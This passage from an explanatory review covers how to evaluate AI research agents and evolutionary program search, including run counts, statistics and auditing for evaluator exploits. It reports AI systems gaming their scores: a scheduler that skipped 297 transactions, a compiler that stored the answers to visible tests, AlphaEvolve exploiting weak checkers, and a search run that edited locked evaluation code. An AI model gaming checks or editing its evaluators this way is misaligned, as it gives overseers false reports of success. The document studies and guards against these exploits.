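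This pattern makes sense, because an agent that discards every change without an immediate gain will get stuck when such gains are rare. But Zou and colleagues divided the tasks using the results they were trying to explain. AdaptiveSearch led overall with 0.208, but it needs to be tested on new tasks, because its developers designed it after seeing how the other agents did on these ones and based one of its settings on data from those runs.

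*FML-bench* (2025), an earlier version of the benchmark with eight tasks, reported that agents with more varied proposals tended to improve more. In the later version, with 18 tasks, Zou and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between final scores and the number of distinct kinds of solution per step. The two versions measured variety differently, which may partly explain why the finding disappeared.

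Systems that automatically rewrite an agent's harness have similarly mixed results. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), they did no better on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than simple ways of using more compute on each task, and their improvements carried over poorly to new tasks. With matched budgets, however, they beat a search baseline by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on the games in EdgeBench. Someone who had tested them on only one of these benchmarks would have reached the wrong general conclusion.

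### Other models

Gupta and colleagues ran 30 harnesses with four open models on three problems: circle packing, the Heilbronn triangle and the second autocorrelation inequality. The 12 combinations of model and problem took more than 3.1 million proposals in total. They ran the baseline, which always edits the best program so far, 30 or 100 times per combination, and every other harness five times.

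Each harness's best of five runs was compared with the best of five runs drawn at random from the baseline's results, and the draw was repeated 100,000 times. The most successful harness edited a randomly chosen earlier program 20% of the time and the best one otherwise. It beat the baseline on at least seven of the 12 combinations in 91% of the draws, compared with 3% for the complete OpenEvolve design.

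The evidence that the top harness beats the baseline is weak, because 30 harnesses were tested. If the top harness were no better than the baseline, a result this strong would occur with a probability of 0.023. But if all 30 were equal to the baseline, we would expect one or two to pass the usual 0.05 threshold by luck. The standard correction multiplies the smallest of the 30 probabilities by 30, which gives about 0.7. Papers that try many versions of a system and report the winner need the same correction.

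The best design also varied by model and problem. Occasionally returning to an older program helped two of the models on the Heilbronn problem and a third model on circle packing, but it lowered scores elsewhere. The complete OpenEvolve design clearly beat the baseline in only one combination, GPT-OSS-20B on Heilbronn. With five runs per harness, the study could easily miss a modest improvement, so it does not show that all harnesses are equally good. It also covers only small and medium-sized open models, and the strongest current models may behave differently.

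*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models in the same harness on eight tasks of four kinds. Each model ran twice on each task, with 30 rounds of search per run. The models are now old, but the way their ranking changed is still instructive.

| Kind of task | Leader after the first round | Leader after the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Planning routes | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
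| Improving prompts | Mistral 24B | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Finding equations | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral 7B |
| Packing bins | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mistral 24B |

Four different models finished first, and none had led after the first round on the same kind of task. Some of these places must be due to luck, since each score averages only four runs. For example, Mistral 7B beat DeepSeek-V3 on equations by 91.8 to 91.1. Mistral 24B had the best final average, 81.6, although it ranked seventh when the models answered without search.

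Final results depended heavily on how often a model's proposals improved on the programs it was given. A statistical model that included only the score without search and the size of each change explained 20% of the variation in final results, and adding this rate raised that to 37%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced some of a good model's proposals with those of a model that improved programs less often, results got worse on route planning and bin packing. A short trial on the actual task may therefore be a better guide to choosing a model than its rank on another benchmark.

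Neither study shows that a ranking of harnesses holds with a much stronger model. FML-bench doesn't either, because all 324 runs used GPT-5.4 and its additional tests changed the model only for Autoresearch. That agent's final scores were best with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while its runs with Claude Opus 4.6 reached their own best results soonest. The token study found that even the advantage of evolutionary search over independent sampling varied with the model.

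### Other budgets

Rankings also change during a run, as they did between the leading models in AutoResearchExam. *AutoAssumption* (2026) gives a smaller example, from three runs each of three harnesses. After two proposed algorithms, OpenEvolve scored 76.1, AIDE 75.4 and AutoAssumption, which changes one assumption at a time, 70.7. After ten, OpenEvolve scored 79.7, AIDE 78.5 and AutoAssumption 79.3. A test that stopped after two algorithms would have put AutoAssumption last, 5.4 points behind OpenEvolve, rather than second and 0.4 points behind.

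Gupta and colleagues used rank correlation to measure how well early scores predict final ones. It is 1 if the runs stay in the same order and 0 if the early order is unrelated to the final one. After 10% of a run, the correlation was between 0 and 0.47. Halfway through, it was above 0.70 in 11 of the 12 combinations and 0.65 in the other.

They then used this pattern to look for good results more efficiently. One plan starts 12 runs with different harnesses, keeps the best five after a quarter of the run, two at the halfway point and one after three quarters. This adds up to ¼ × (12 + 5 + 2 + 1) = 5 complete runs. In simulations that reused the existing runs, the plan averaged 85.75% on their scale, compared with 84.35% for the best of five baseline runs and 84.54% for five complete runs with different harnesses. However, with one model on the Heilbronn problem, the plan scored 52.4% and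 the baseline 56.1%.

Stopping weak runs early is sensible for someone who only wants a good program. In a comparison of systems, it would penalise any system that starts slowly, and the stopped runs would have no final scores.

### Choosing the number of runs when money is short

On circle packing, where TurboEvolve's runs cost about $2 each, forty runs of two systems would cost $160. At the $282 per run that Claude Opus 5.5 cost on TasteVal, they would cost over $22,000. An experimenter who can't afford forty runs of everything can proceed as follows:

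1. Decide what to claim before starting. A claim about a typical run needs an average, while a claim about the best of five needs the expected best of five. Choose the budget per run at the same time.
2. Run each system about five times on one or two practice tasks and calculate the standard deviation of its scores, s.
3. Choose the smallest difference worth detecting, d. Comparing two averages on one task takes roughly 16 × (s/d)² runs per system for an 80% chance of detecting it. If s is 0.03 and d is 0.02, that is 36 runs. If this is too expensive, the experiment can detect only larger differences.
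4. For a claim about a whole kind of task, add tasks before adding runs. Suppose the true difference between two systems varies as much from task to task as the measured difference varies from run to run. Then three runs on each of 20 tasks give an average difference with little more than half the error of 12 runs on each of five tasks, for the same 60 runs per system.
5. Give the baseline as many runs as the new system, and publish all the scores, including those of failed runs.

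The formula in step 3 works poorly when most runs end at one of two scores, as often happens in packing problems. In that case, comparing how many runs reached a target works better.

One run shows that a system can reach a score. That is enough to establish a new mathematical record, because anyone can check the object the system found. But a single run of each system gives almost no evidence of which is better, unless the experimenter already knows that their scores barely vary between runs or has run each system once on each of many tasks.

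Three runs per system give a rough idea of the spread, but on a single task they can't rule out luck, even when all three runs of one system beat all three of the other. Two identical systems would produce that result, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time. With five runs each, this falls to 0.8%. Three runs on each of many tasks can still show that one system is better on most of them, as they do for The AI Scientist v2 and AIRA.

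Forty runs are enough for a fairly precise average and a good estimate of the best of five or ten, but success rates are less certain. If 4 of 40 runs reach a target, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 3% to 24%. If none do, the system may still be able to reach it, since at FunSearch's success rate all forty runs would fail 31% of the time. Forty runs on one task with one model are evidence about only that task and that model.

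## Checking that the best-scoring program did the task

An evaluator can score almost every program correctly and still produce a false result, because most papers publish the highest score. If one program in 10,000 gets a falsely high score, a run of 200 programs has a 2% chance of containing at least one, and forty such runs have a 55% chance. One false score among those 8,000 programs would barely change the average, but it could be the highest score and therefore the one published.

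Evolutionary search makes this problem worse because it builds new programs from the highest-scoring ones. In one run that *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* examined, the 69 highest-scoring programs all relied on the same evaluator error, and over a third of all proposals received the false score.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out what happens as the number of samples grows. Suppose a share p of samples is correct and the evaluator accepts all of these, along with a share f of the wrong ones. If a system picks at random among the accepted samples, its chance of picking a correct one cannot exceed

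p / (p + f(1 − p)).

If p and f are both 1%, the limit is about 50%, however many samples the system draws. Research-automation agents instead pick the program with the highest score, so the limit depends only on the top-scoring programs. If the search can find a false score higher than any program that does the task can reach, more searching makes a false winner almost certain.

### The scheduler that skipped 297 transactions

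In the transaction-scheduling task, each program orders three workloads of 100 transactions. The score is 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan), where the makespan is the time the schedule takes to finish. According to *Evolution or Illusion?*, the evaluator checked that each schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all of them. These were the best programs from forty runs of each strategy:

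| Strategy | Transactions scheduled | Makespan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 | about 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 | 46 | 21,277 |

AdaEvolve's best-scoring program scheduled only one transaction from each workload and scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling. When the IBM researchers counted only complete schedules, AdaEvolve's ratio fell to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02, while EvoX's stayed at 1.04.

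Only two of AdaEvolve's forty runs found the three-transaction schedule, so a comparison with three runs would have missed it about 85% of the time. Testing with only one model can also miss a flaw in the evaluator. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs scheduled every transaction, although the evaluator had the same flaw.

### The other four tasks

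On the other tasks, the researchers also checked the best program from each run. The last column shows how this affected evolutionary search's advantage over sampling.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs affected | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 | 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | No data delivered | 2 of 113 | Under 0.1% |
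| Cloudcast | Misreported costs | 2 of 113 | 1.08 to 1.05 |
| PRISM | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 | None: already excluded |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn triangle | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |

How much false winners distorted the results did not depend on how common they were. They were most frequent on PRISM, but the logs recorded the share of requests served, so the researchers could exclude them before comparing strategies. Without that record, a false winner would have come first under all three strategies. On transaction scheduling, only 3 of 120 runs had false winners, but those runs created the largest advantage in the study.

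The misreported costs on Cloudcast were harder to find. The evaluator calculated the cost of sending data using the prices in the program's own plan instead of those in the real network. Running the program again gave the same wrong cost, and the researchers found the error only when they compared the network in the plan with the real one.

The evaluators for circle packing and the Heilbronn problem check the submitted object directly, which explains why they have no known exploits. Other mathematical evaluators can be less reliable. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited gaps in its checkers, for example when a condition had to hold everywhere but the checker tested only a finite set of points. A function that is required to be positive could pass such a check and still be negative between the tested points.

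### Speed-ups that disappear

Some speed benchmarks have needed even larger corrections. KernelBench has a model write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics processor, and compares their speed with that of the standard library PyTorch. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made two changes. It switched on a fast mode for matrix multiplication in PyTorch, which takes one line of code and was off in the original baseline. It also tested each kernel on four sets of inputs: the original numbers, those numbers multiplied by 3, those numbers multiplied by 0.01, and those numbers with their signs reversed.

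The average speed-up of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch. The hidden inputs caught errors that the original tests had missed. One task was to replace negative numbers with zero, but the original test inputs contained no negative numbers, so a program that returned its input unchanged passed with a speed-up of 374.

Most of the overall drop from 1.43 to 0.88, however, came from the fairer baseline, so it is mainly evidence of a weak reference program and only partly of scoring exploits. On tasks that combine several operations, the new baseline alone lowered GPT-5.5's speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden inputs lowered it only to 0.85. The hidden inputs mattered more on single operations, where they lowered the speed-up from 1.37 to 1.17 before the baseline was changed.

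A stricter check can make a model look better. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the numerical tolerance tenfold, GPT-5.5's average speed-up on single operations rose from 0.90 to 1.25, because the average included only correct kernels and the stricter rule had disqualified many slow ones. Papers should therefore report the share of tasks solved alongside the average speed-up.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares public scores, which the agent can see, with private ones. Its appendix includes an earlier version of the work, in which the public score for 43 GPU tasks was the speed of a kernel on its own and the private score was the speed of training a complete model that used the kernel. In 73.8% of the optimisations, the public score improved but the private one did not. The figure was 46.8% on ten programming-contest problems, where the private score used a larger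 set of test cases. On the GPU tasks, the gap between the public and private success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

Zhao and colleagues call all these cases reward hacking, which seems too broad. A faster kernel can make no measurable difference to training if it accounts for only a small part of the total time. Timing error would then put the private result below 1 in about half of such cases. The figures are good evidence that public gains often fail to carry over to private results, but they don't measure how often an agent exploited the evaluator.

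The main SpecBench experiments include a clearer case, in which an agent had to write a C compiler. Its search produced a working compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but selected a program that had stored the answers to the visible tests. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

### The audit

| Step | Cost | What it can miss |
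|---|---|---|
| 1. Check coverage as well as validity | A few lines of code per task | Requirements nobody thought to check |
| 2. Re-run the winners | About six re-runs per run in the IBM study | Evaluator errors that the re-run repeats |
| 3. Test them on hidden inputs | More data and more evaluations | Errors that affect visible and hidden inputs alike |
| 4. Apply the same checks to every system | Steps 1 to 3 for each rival and baseline | A check that is wrong for all of them |
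| 5. Record the checks during the run | One stored number per proposal | Anything that number does not measure |
| 6. Report scores before and after | One extra column | Exploits that survived the audit |

Validity means that the program's output obeys the rules, and coverage means that the output includes everything the task required. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), which describes a search for ways to save memory in language models, recommends checking the form, number and range of the outputs inside the evaluator. The search had found two ways to exploit the same missing check.

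Finding such a gap before the search starts wastes the least effort. An experimenter can submit an empty answer, a partial answer and a known good one, and check whether the evaluator scores them correctly. *Veritas* (2026) describes a more thorough version, in which a language model reads the evaluator's code and writes programs meant to expose errors. Among 82 tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, this method found 27 whose official evaluator accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. Evaluators that are too strict also distort a comparison, because they penalise whichever system uses the rejected form.

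Re-running only the final winner of each run is not enough, because the next-best program may contain the same error. The IBM researchers went through each run in order and re-ran a program only if it would have beaten the best valid score so far. They re-ran about six programs per run instead of 200. This method would still take a lot of compute in machine-learning research, where six 12-hour trainings would use 72 GPU-hours.

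A re-run is most useful when it does not share code with the original evaluator. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes such a re-run. The search used ordinary rounded arithmetic to reduce an upper bound on how quickly the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. A separate program then converted the winning solution to exact fractions and rounded every logarithm in the direction that could not make the bound look better than it was.

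An audit after the search cannot recover the budget a system spent improving an exploit. The IBM researchers dropped three scheduling runs because all their top programs relied on the evaluator's error. With a correct evaluator, those runs might have found good schedules. If the top programs in many runs rely on an exploit, the fairest remedy is to correct the evaluator and repeat the search for every system.

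### Hidden inputs and luck

Hidden inputs also catch programs that did the task honestly but scored well by luck. *EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) used AdaEvolve to improve programs that rank hotels for a booking site, then tested the winners on about 60,000 hotel searches not used in selection. In the first experiment, the agent could change only the training objective. Scores rose steadily as the agent worked, but on the hidden data the best program beat its starting version by only 0.0002, well within chance. The margin of error on the data used for selection was 0.007 to 0.009, larger than most of the real effects.

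In the second experiment, the agent could change the whole ranking program, and about 70% of the gains remained. As a quick test before any search, Patel and Patel suggest writing one improved program by hand and checking that its gain is clearly larger than the measurement error. They required a gain 2.5 times the measurement error.

Hidden inputs can share the weaknesses of the visible ones. On one KernelBench task, the output was an average over about a billion numbers, and a faulty kernel paired many of those numbers with the wrong labels. Because the data was random, the average hardly changed, and the kernel passed all four tests. Structured inputs, such as labels that follow a pattern, would have been more likely to expose the fault.

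A program that gives correct answers can also have its speed measured incorrectly. In *InferenceBench* (2026), where agents try to make language models run faster, one submission narrowly passed the accuracy check with a reported speed of 118 million tokens per second, which was a measurement error. Comparing each reported speed with the hardware's theoretical maximum would catch errors this large with almost no extra work.

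Slow, realistic tests take too long to run on every proposal. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a paper on using AI to design computer systems, recommends starting with a quick, rough evaluator and moving to more accurate ones. The final comparison should use scores from the most accurate evaluator.

### Equal checks, recorded and reported

Auditing only the surprising result can create a new false ranking. If the IBM researchers had corrected only AdaEvolve's scheduling score, OpenEvolve would have ranked first with its own false ratio of 1.14. The baseline needs the same checks, since independently sampled programs can also exploit an evaluator.

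Recording has to be set up before the search starts. The IBM researchers note that they would not have needed any of their re-runs if they had stored one coverage figure per program. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematical study that used AlphaEvolve, the log recorded how often each program broke the required conditions, so the researchers could spot perfect scores that came from weak tests or faulty scoring. The program under test must not be able to change these records. In the search for memory-saving methods, a long run eventually edited evaluation code that was supposed to be locked.

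The results table should give each system's score before and after the audit, the number of programs removed and the rule that removed them. The rule matters because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as an exploit. Zhang and colleagues allow a kernel that works only for the array sizes in the task, since fixing the sizes is a normal way to make GPU code fast, but they reject one that works only for positive numbers. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) similarly argues that tuning software to one fixed workload can be good engineering, so a benchmark has to state whether it measures speed on that workload or on a family of workloads.

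### Language models as judges

A language model can read a winning program and look for exploits that the tests missed. This costs little per program, but the model's errors can be hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to examine the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after both corrections.

| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Both judges flagged it | 6 |
| Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it | 8 |
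| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 |
| Neither flagged it | 405 |

Both judges flagged six kernels, and a manual review found that four were exploits and two were legitimate optimisations. Only Claude flagged another eight, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications that happened to pass the tests. A rule that rejected only kernels flagged by both judges would have kept these eight. Only GPT-5.5 flagged another 34, which were mostly debatable cases, such as the handling of undefined values. We can't tell from the table how many exploits both judges missed among the other 405.

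Adding more judges may not help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that when programs avoided the task, judges often dismissed this as poor engineering, even when given a more direct prompt.

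False alarms are also a problem when exploits are rare. In the same study, the judges unanimously flagged 3.5% of harmless cases. At that rate, if 10 of 1,000 programs were exploits, the judges would flag about 35 harmless ones. A person therefore needs to read the flagged programs before removing any.

Language-model judges work better alongside checks that run the code. Deng and colleagues compared one speed benchmark's language-model judge with another's check for programs that behave differently while being timed. Each caught exploits that the other missed, so the researchers combined them. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another benchmark for GPU kernels, also uses both methods, which together rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.
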